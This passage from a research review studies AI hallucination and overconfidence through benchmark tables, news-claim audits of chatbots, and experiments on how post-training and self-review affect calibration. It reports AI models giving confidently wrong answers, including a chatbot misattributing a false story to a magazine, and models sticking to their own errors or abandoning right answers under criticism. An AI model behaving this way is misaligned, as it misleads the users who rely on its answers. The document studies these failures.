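| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate of the four models but, like model B in the earlier example, gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 by both other measures.

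Which model is better depends on how harmful wrong answers are. If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 scores $79 - 12k$ per hundred questions and Carbon scores $58 - 4.6k$, so Fable 5.2 is better when $k$ is below about 2.8. The benchmark's net score uses $k = 1$, which is reasonable for a quiz but much too low for questions about drug doses.

The lowest rate is easy to misread, as news coverage of it shows. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinated at a rate of 4.2% on factual questions. This agrees with Artificial Analysis's own listing of 4% for Carbon at its medium reasoning setting, but the rate at the high setting was 11%. The rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Voss places Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% correctly, so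 its hallucinations make up at most 2.3% of the whole test. The article also calls the model unreleased, although *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) had covered its general release three days earlier.

### Whether accuracy and hallucination rise together

Among the four models in the table, the more accurate the model, the higher its hallucination rate. This is partly due to the arithmetic described above, since a more accurate model has fewer questions in the denominator. The smaller denominator explains all of the difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, because the share of questions answered wrongly went down.

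From Google's Argon to its Carbon model, accuracy rose from 48% to 58%, and the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, rose from 4% to 11%. Higher accuracy raises this rate even when the number of wrong answers stays the same, but that effect is too small to explain the increase. Argon gave about 2 wrong answers per hundred questions, and the same number would have given Carbon a rate of 5%. Carbon gave between 4 and 5 wrong answers per hundred. It still had a higher net score, because it gained about four right answers for each extra wrong one.

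Other comparisons don't fit the pattern. On the first version of the benchmark, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high) tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Carbon and Opus 5.5 differ by about seven points in accuracy but by 39 in hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current version, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues give a reason why a small model might do well on this measure. A model with no Māori can decline every question in the language, but one with a little Māori has to estimate which of its answers are likely to be right.

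The companies' ranking has also changed. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions to high accuracy. By the following spring, Artificial Analysis listed xAI's Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate, 17%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 on the same version of the test. By October, Google had the lowest rates, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was level with GPT-6 Astra. The order should not have changed so much within a year if confident error were a fixed consequence of capability or of one company's general approach.

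The reasoning setting can matter more than the change from one model to the next. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium and 11% at high. Fable 5.2 barely changed across its top three settings. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, which implies that wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13% of questions. Extra reasoning seems to make Carbon commit to an answer more often and to have little effect on Fable 5.2. One Carbon figure was listed before the model's general release and the other after it, so Google may also have changed the model in between.

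### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI has published results on factual questions for several generations of models, mostly on SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have one right answer. Like AA-Omniscience, SimpleQA counts wrong answers separately from questions the model did not attempt. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two small reasoning models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the direct successor of o4-mini, and gpt-5-thinking as the direct successor of o3.

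| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, share of answers given | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, share of responses that were not right | 99% | 33% |

o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong three times out of four. Its successor made about a third as many errors but also gave slightly fewer correct answers, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead.

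The abstentions of gpt-5-thinking-mini also seem fairly well targeted. If o4-mini had abstained on an extra 51% of questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen by about 12 points. The newer model was only two points less accurate than o4-mini, so most of its abstentions must have been on questions it would have got wrong, unless it could also answer many more questions correctly than o4-mini. The targeting was far from perfect, since the newer model was still wrong slightly more often than right when it did answer.

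OpenAI's models did not become steadily more cautious. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The company suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise when it doesn't know the answer. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined, so the ability to reason at length can't be enough to make a model cautious. Something in how OpenAI trained or configured o4-mini must have made it less likely to decline.

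The announcement of GPT-5 in August 2025 included another test of how models respond to questions they can't answer. OpenAI deleted the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. o3 still answered confidently, as though it could see the chart, 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Greater knowledge of the world cannot explain the improvement, because it can't supply a missing image. It also can't supply the information missing from the question about the dog in *AbstentionBench*.

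GPT-5 was not equally cautious on every kind of question. The small model's SimpleQA figures correspond to a hallucination rate of 33% by the AA-Omniscience formula, but GPT-5 (high) had a rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience. The models differed in size and answered different questions, so the gap has several possible causes. Still, a developer's success on one factual benchmark is weak evidence of success on another. GPT-6 Astra's later rate of 50% looks like an improvement on 81%, but the question set had changed, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

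OpenAI's more recent documentation makes the series hard to extend. The hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one test, which covers conversations that users flagged. Such a sample is useful for checking whether a new model has fixed known problems, but it can't give the overall error rate. It is also likely to miss the errors that matter most here, since a user who believes a convincing wrong answer has no reason to flag it.

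### Audits of chatbots on false news claims

The tests so far cut models off from the internet, but most popular chatbots can search it. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. One question was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed that the story was true. Each chatbot got 30 questions, which produced 180 answers in all.

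An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the false story at the start, analysed the premise or sources accurately in the body, and reached the right conclusion. Other answers counted as muddled or as complete failures. On average, the six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled.

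The rule about the opening of an answer is strict, but it catches errors that a search for hedges would miss. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A test that counted only unhedged errors as confident would have excluded this one, though the answer would have misled a reader who stopped after the first paragraph. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal use and that many of the "failed" responses contained helpful context and links.

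The audit also shows that a chatbot's errors can depend on its sources. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. Repeating a false article that the model has just retrieved is a different mistake from inventing a botanist's birthplace, and changing the search system might fix the first without retraining the model.

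NewsGuard's regular audits have also found wide differences between products. In August 2025, according to Euronews (2025), 10% of Claude's answers contained a false claim, compared with 17% of Gemini's, 40% of ChatGPT's and 57% of Inflection's Pi's. None of Perplexity's answers contained a false claim in 2024, but almost half did a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard picks new claims from the news for each round, so a change in results between rounds can reflect how hard the claims are as well as how good the chatbots are.

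Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, examined persistence over time, meaning whether a model repeats an error when asked the same question after a correction has appeared online. Over five months, it asked versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions before and after publishing each of its fact checks, and recorded 39 major errors. After publication, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong date for footage of a march. The charity did not give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be converted into a rate, and its examples don't show how often a published correction made a difference.

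### Why the differences do not isolate preference training

Google's Argon and Carbon are among the most capable models available, and both decline most of the questions they can't answer. If Google trains its models on human preferences, as the major developers generally do, this is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which preference training makes frequent confident errors unavoidable.

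Everything above is compatible with the weaker version, that preference training pushes models towards confident error and developers can counteract it. Between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data, the example answers used in SFT, the instructions to raters, the reward for abstaining in RLVR, or all of them. Any one of these could have raised abstention from 1% to 52%. Changes like these could also explain the difference between Argon and Carbon. Carbon's two reasoning settings suggest that the rate can nearly triple even with no change in training. In the audits of chatbots, the answers also depended on search results and product design.

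## The same model before and after preference training

Comparing one model before and after post-training removes the differences in pretraining data and architecture that separate commercial products. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran such a comparison at Anthropic as a side experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. The RLHF versions looked badly miscalibrated. The researchers then adjusted the RLHF models' "temperature" by dividing their raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, which turns a split of 99% to 1% between two options into 86% to 14%. This largely fixed calibration on three separate tests, so RLHF seemed to have exaggerated the models' confidence but left it informative.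 Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that a temperature change could not fix. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a possible case, in which this kind of adjustment only reduced a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known with two calibration plots for a set of multiple-choice exam questions. ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. A newer model could still be better calibrated than an older one. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% at a similar probability. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that asking the model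 how sure it was partly fixed the problem. The percentages that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They tested five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned versions released by the same developers. The 22,267 questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying obscurity. Each model answered by always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers again counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its average token probability was at least 95%.

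| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Increase | Accuracy, base → tuned | Wrong, as a share of answers at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 52.3% → 41.6% | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 45.9% → 37.9% | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 55.3% → 45.6% | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 57.7% → 47.6% | 3% → 11% |
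| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 51.0% → 43.4% | 4% → 23% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the change in reliability more directly than the raw increase. When a base model gave an answer with at least 95% confidence, it was right about as often as that confidence implied. After tuning, such answers were right only 74% to 89% of the time.

The raw number of confident errors also rose because the tuned models gave two to four times as many answers at that level, most of them correct. Tuned Mistral-7B gave 5,499 and got 1,366 of them wrong. A perfectly calibrated model would have got at most 5% wrong, or about 275, so roughly 1,100 of Mistral's errors are a sign of overconfidence.

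Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were factually wrong. The tuned Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99.2% confidence, and the tuned Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with 98.7% confidence.

Confident errors made up 9.3% of Qwen3-14B's answers and 7.9% of Qwen3-8B's, even though the larger model was more accurate overall. They also made up 16% of the larger model's wrong answers, compared with 13% of the smaller model's. But Qwen3-14B gave many more confident right answers too, so its answers given with at least 95% confidence were slightly more likely to be right than Qwen3-8B's. Part of the difference in confident errors existed before tuning, since the larger base model already had about twice as many as the smaller one.

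### Removing the chat format

Instruction-tuned models usually receive each question wrapped in special markers that show whose turn it is. To test whether this format caused the models' confidence, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a plain prompt consisting of "Q:", the question and "A:".

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt | Share of the increase that remained |
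|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

They concluded that changes to the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence. The last column, again calculated from their counts, does not support this for Llama or Qwen, where most of the increase disappeared when the chat format was removed. But the format's effect also comes from training, because post-training taught the model how to behave after the chat markers, and people who use a chatbot always get that behaviour. The test suggests that much of the confidence is specific to the chat assistant role, and that some of it carries over into plain text.

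The plain prompt also differed from the base models' prompt, which began with an instruction and two worked examples, one asking who wrote *1984* and the other asking for the capital of France. From these examples, a model learns to reply with just a name. Without them, a tuned model may answer in a sentence, and the extra words can lower its average token probability. The plain-prompt counts could therefore be too low.

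### From base model to RLVR

Comparing successive versions of Tülu 3 can show which stage of post-training raised confidence, which the five pairs cannot show. The Tülu 3 versions' answers stayed at about three tokens, so changes in length can't explain the trend in confidence.

| Tülu 3 8B | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of questions | Wrong, as a share of answers at 95% or more | First-token entropy |
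|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 63 | 6.5% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. For the first token, the base model's entropy is equivalent to an even choice among nearly 40 tokens, and the final model's to an even choice among seven.

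SFT added 195 confident errors, DPO 363 and RLVR 231. DPO, the only stage that used preference comparisons, added the most, but the other two stages together accounted for more than half of the increase. These shares might differ if the stages came in another order, since each stage changes the model that the next one starts from.

The same DPO stage raised Tülu's abstention recall in *AbstentionBench*. Preference training can therefore make a model better at declining to answer flawed questions while raising the token probabilities of its wrong answers to ordinary questions.

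Huang and colleagues tested a second sequence of models, based on an older Mistral-7B. Confident errors rose 3.5-fold, from 186 in the base model to 655 after DPO. The SFT version made 13, but that count is not comparable because its answers were longer. The DPO version's wrong answers were longer still, averaging 41 tokens, so they could pass the 95% threshold only if the model gave very high probability to the phrasing as well as the name.

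Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoided this problem with a measure that doesn't depend on phrasing. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's confidence was the share of samples in the largest group. They tested SFT and DPO models built on the same older Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

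The team also ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. These results support the main finding of Huang and colleagues over a much wider range of sizes and with a different measure of confidence. However, the post-trained models had again gone through several kinds of training.

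### Adding more preference training

Huang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of preference training. They gave the tuned Mistral-7B additional DPO as a baseline for a modified version of DPO. One pass through 3,000 preference pairs raised its confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,641, while its accuracy fell from 47.8% to 47.1%. After eight passes, it made 2,409 confident errors and its accuracy was 43.8%.

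The result of a single training pass depended on the settings. Training on a set of preference data from Anthropic produced 1,718 confident errors. Doubling $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, produced 1,595, slightly fewer than the model made before the extra training.

A small amount of DPO therefore had little effect, and the large increase came from repeating the same dataset many more times. But the model had already gone through post-training, which may have produced most of the effect before the experiment began. The dataset was also small, with less than a tenth as many prompts as OpenAI's labelers ranked for InstructGPT.

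### Repeated sampling and late layers

At a temperature of 0.7, which allows moderate randomness, 68.4% of the tuned Mistral-7B's confident errors recurred in ten new samples, as did 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's. At a temperature of 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, the figures fell to 44.1% and 49.5%. The new samples rarely contained the right answer, which appeared about 6% or 7% of the time at the lower temperature.

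Some of this persistence follows from the definition of a confident error. If the three tokens of a name have an average probability of 95%, the model should produce the whole name on about 86% of single attempts at a temperature of 1. The reported figures are lower, perhaps because an error had to recur in nearly all ten samples to count as persistent. The paper describes these figures as shares of errors in one place and shares of generations in another.

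Asking the model again is a poor way to detect these errors. Among answers at 95% or more, agreement across samples barely distinguished right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The spread of probabilities in the model's final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so there was some sign of uncertainty even when the model kept giving the same answer.

Huang and colleagues also looked at where in the network the confidence forms. Mistral-7B processes text through 32 layers. A technique called the logit lens converts the network's internal state after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Up to about layer 26, the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. Over the next few layers, the gap grew to more than four points, which makes the first token over 50 times as probable as the second.

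This happened for right answers as well as wrong ones, and in the base model as well as the tuned one. In the tuned model, the eventual first token took the lead for good at layer 28.4 on average for confident errors and at layer 27.3 for confident right answers. The base model's averages were 27.9 and 27.2. Late confidence is therefore not a sign that an answer is wrong, and the timing is not evidence that preference training is responsible. Some similarity was to be expected, because the researchers had selected only answers that ended with high confidence. Tuning did change how many wrong answers went through this process.

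They also found that on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer was among the model's top five in 46% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 56% of Qwen3-8B's. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, this was true of only 21% and 28%. Many confident errors about well-known facts are therefore close calls, though the output probabilities don't show it, while errors about obscure facts more often reflect missing knowledge.

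The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using Mistral-7B's internal states. These worked about as well after ten passes of DPO, with an AUROC of 0.774 at layer 16, as they had before it (0.753). DPO had raised the model's stated probabilities without erasing its internal information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

### Problems with the counts

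The paper reports different counts for the same model in different tests. The tuned Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in the five-pair comparison but 924 in the test of the chat format, while its base version has 50 and 92. The tuned model therefore has about 35 times as many confident errors as the base model in the first test and about ten times as many in the second. The tuned Mistral-7B's count rises between the two tests, from 1,366 to 1,630. Elsewhere, the paper describes this tuned Mistral model as an unaligned base model.

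The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile. In the five-pair comparison, tuning lowered every model's accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, but in a breakdown by dataset, it raised every model's accuracy. Mistral-7B, for example, went from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Tuning can't have done both on the same questions under the same conditions, so either the prompts or scoring differed, or some of the numbers are wrong. The discrepancy matters because a fall in accuracy creates confident errors even if confidence stays the same. Still, confident errors rose at least tenfold in both sets of results, so it is much more certain that they increased than by exactly how much.

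The comparison also reflects more than preference training. According to Xie and colleagues, the final training stage for Qwen3, the model with the 35-fold increase, was GRPO rather than DPO. All five models are small by current standards.

### Different training on the same data

Two experiments trained copies of one model in different ways, which gives a cleaner comparison of methods. Xie and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and trained it with SFT, GRPO or DPO for 1,600 steps each. All three versions used the same 35,000 examples, which included questions about whether an answer was correct. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the results were:

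| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT was the only method that greatly improved calibration. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE, but most of the reduction came from higher accuracy, and DPO made the confidence scores slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the researchers sorted the DPO model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Nine groups had an average confidence of almost exactly 100%, though their accuracy ranged from 76% to 96%. In the SFT model, average confidence in the same nine groups ranged from 76% to 99%, close to their accuracy.

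The starting model had already gone through GRPO, so the experiment is clearer evidence that SFT can correct overconfidence than that GRPO or DPO creates it. The DPO data also contained no human preferences, so the result is evidence about the DPO objective rather than about people's preference for assertive answers. The preferred response was the correct answer, and the rejected one was either a random wrong label or an empty string.

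SFT improved calibration here but added confident errors in Tülu 3, probably because the training examples differed. Xie and colleagues trained the model on correct answers to the kinds of question they later tested, and on judging its own answers, so the training data reflected how often it was wrong. General SFT data consists largely of good answers on many subjects, and a model that imitates them may learn to give a definite answer even when it doesn't know the answer.

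Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared SFT with GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes. They trained each model on 500 examples, either commonsense multiple-choice questions or messages to classify as safe or unsafe. The reward for GRPO was 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. These are the commonsense results, with ECE in percentage points:

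| Model | Accuracy: start / SFT / GRPO | ECE: start / SFT / GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5% / 68.6% / 73.7% | 29.9 / 7.4 / 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0% / 79.1% / 81.8% | 21.0 / 8.8 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% / 81.3% / 83.8% | 16.8 / 6.0 / 14.8 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy, while SFT gave much better calibration. At every size, GRPO lowered ECE by slightly less than it raised accuracy, so the models' confidence can hardly have fallen. The paper's "base" models appear to be Qwen3 after post-training, which would explain why they were overconfident from the start.

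The GRPO models also reasoned before deciding, while the SFT models answered at once, and this affects what the confidence score measures. In cases where a starting model was almost certain of its answer, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases and was again almost certain. The probability of the final token seems to reflect how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and to give little indication of whether the reasoning is right.

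Sampling whole chains of reasoning can give the opposite result. When Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often complete answers agreed, models that reasoned through grade-school maths problems were underconfident. Different chains often reached different answers, but the most common answer was almost always right.

### What RLVR implies about the cause

Confident errors rose when Tülu 3 went through RLVR, whose reward involves no human preferences. GRPO with a reward for correct answers also left Qwen3's overconfidence largely in place. People's preference for confident answers therefore can't be the only cause of high token probabilities on wrong answers.

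A reward for correctness can have this effect by itself. Suppose that, given what a model knows, the correct answer is Lyon in 60% of similar cases and Geneva in the other 40%. Training on enough correct answers of this kind would teach the model to give the two cities those probabilities. But if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model would earn an average of 0.52 by splitting its answers 60 to 40, and 0.60 by always choosing Lyon. Training with this reward therefore pushes the probability of Lyon towards 100%, even though Lyon is wrong in 40% of cases.

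Yaldiz and colleagues describe another obstacle, which is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces, and the starting models rarely produced a less confident response for it to strengthen. The researchers drew 64 responses to each question from these models, and the final decision had a probability above 99% in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses. They expect RLVR to create overconfidence even in a model that starts out well calibrated, but they did not test this.

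Human preferences may still make the problem worse. In Tülu 3, DPO added more confident errors than RLVR did, but the two stages are not directly comparable. A fair test would train copies of one SFT model on the same questions, rewarding some for answers people prefer and others for correct answers. It would also need to record the answers' wording and token probabilities.

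## Tests of whether models keep a wrong answer

When researchers drew new answers from the tuned Mistral-7B, each in a new conversation, about two-thirds of its confident errors recurred. But a user who doubts an answer will usually object in the same conversation, with the first answer still in the context. Models then sometimes keep a wrong answer that they would reject if the user had given it. They also sometimes drop a right answer because the user asked if they were sure.

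### Hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of seeing an earlier answer from the effect of an objection. Most of their results come from Google's Gemma 3 12B. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice after adjusting the temperature to improve calibration.

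The second turn repeated the question and either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". It also described an adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer hidden. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. Gemma then gave a final answer. The researchers tested all 36 combinations of these conditions on each of 2,000 questions.

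A language model has no access to its first answer unless the answer is in the prompt, so this experiment can be run on models but not on people, who would remember what they had said.

| Gemma 3 12B | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Switched, adviser disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Excess confidence, no advice | 0.001 | 0.210 |
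| Excess confidence, adviser disagreed | −0.300 | 0.086 |

The last two rows compare the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. When the only new information in the prompt was Gemma's first answer, with no advice, Gemma never switched, and its confidence in that answer was 21 points too high.

Disagreement had the opposite effect. If $p$ is the model's initial confidence and $a$ is the adviser's accuracy, then after a disagreement the chance that the first answer is right is

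$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep the answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule implies, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far. An overreaction to disagreement of that size would take the model in the example from 80% to 37%, and it would switch answers.

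By Bayes' rule, a model choosing between two options should switch to an adviser's answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched to the answer of an adviser with 70% accuracy unless its initial confidence was above 96%. When the adviser's accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance, the cutoff was still 77%.

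Kumaran and colleagues also tested other explanations for the bias towards the first answer. To see if the model was just copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It dropped the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still processing the question. But it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, on a task it could do perfectly. In another experiment, they told the model that the answer it saw came from a different model of similar size, and the bias disappeared.

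GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible, though the researchers tested o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition. They could not check whether o1-preview overreacted to disagreement because OpenAI did not expose its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues published a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 with the same two main findings.

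The main results combine cases where the first answer was right with cases where it was wrong. Gemma's first answers were correct about three-quarters of the time, so keeping them was usually the better choice. The bias toward keeping the first answer becomes harmful when that answer is wrong and the objection is sound.

### The same wrong answer from the user

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives more direct evidence about wrong answers. The researchers took four-option multiple-choice questions and presented each option in turn, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, so three of the four answers to each question were wrong. Across six instruction-tuned models, confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 16 points on P(True), 18 points on a stated percentage, and 27 points on a verbal scale from "very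 low" to "very high".

Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 135% to 243% when the user gave the answers, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its "own" answers, by 8 to 22 points. Some of the gap may be due to a slight difference in wording, since one prompt said "your answer" and the other said "the answer".

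Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct such errors when they continue writing. He planted the same mistake, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished reply. His "blind spot" score compares how often the model then reached the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}$$

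A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models that answered without a long chain of reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. These models evidently had the knowledge to fix many of the errors they did not correct.

However, planted errors differ from the ones that models normally make. When Tsui presented models' natural errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge, or hard to spot for other reasons. Removing the blind spot might therefore fix only a small share of the wrong answers that users see.

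### Asking a model to check its own work

Researchers had noticed by 2023 that language models tend to stick to their first answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always said "Yes" or "No" before explaining. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685.

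When shown the false supporting claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Every claim was false, so a general tendency to say "no" would inflate these figures. GPT-4 was more capable overall but answered 16.6% of the original questions correctly, compared with 39.9% for ChatGPT. Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced errors.

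In early tests, models asked to review their answers could not reliably tell which ones needed changing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some reported successes depended on stopping the review as soon as the answer was right, which requires knowing the right answer. When reviews were stopped this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. After two rounds of review without this help, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

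Models from 2025 still had this problem on some subjects. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, self-review made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models that did not use extended reasoning. The models repeated their original answer in 56.1% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong. Right answers usually became wrong because the model mistakenly decided they contained an error.

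The results depend heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models review their own answers without outside feedback. One task was a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. Solving such a puzzle is hard, but checking a solution is easy. Another was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. These percentages, calculated from their results, show what happened to the answers that were wrong at first and to those that were right:

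| Model | Logic: wrong answers that stayed wrong | Logic: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers that stayed wrong | Exam: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 90% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 0% | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32% | 1% | 83% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42% | 1% | 81% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 0% | 84% | 27% |

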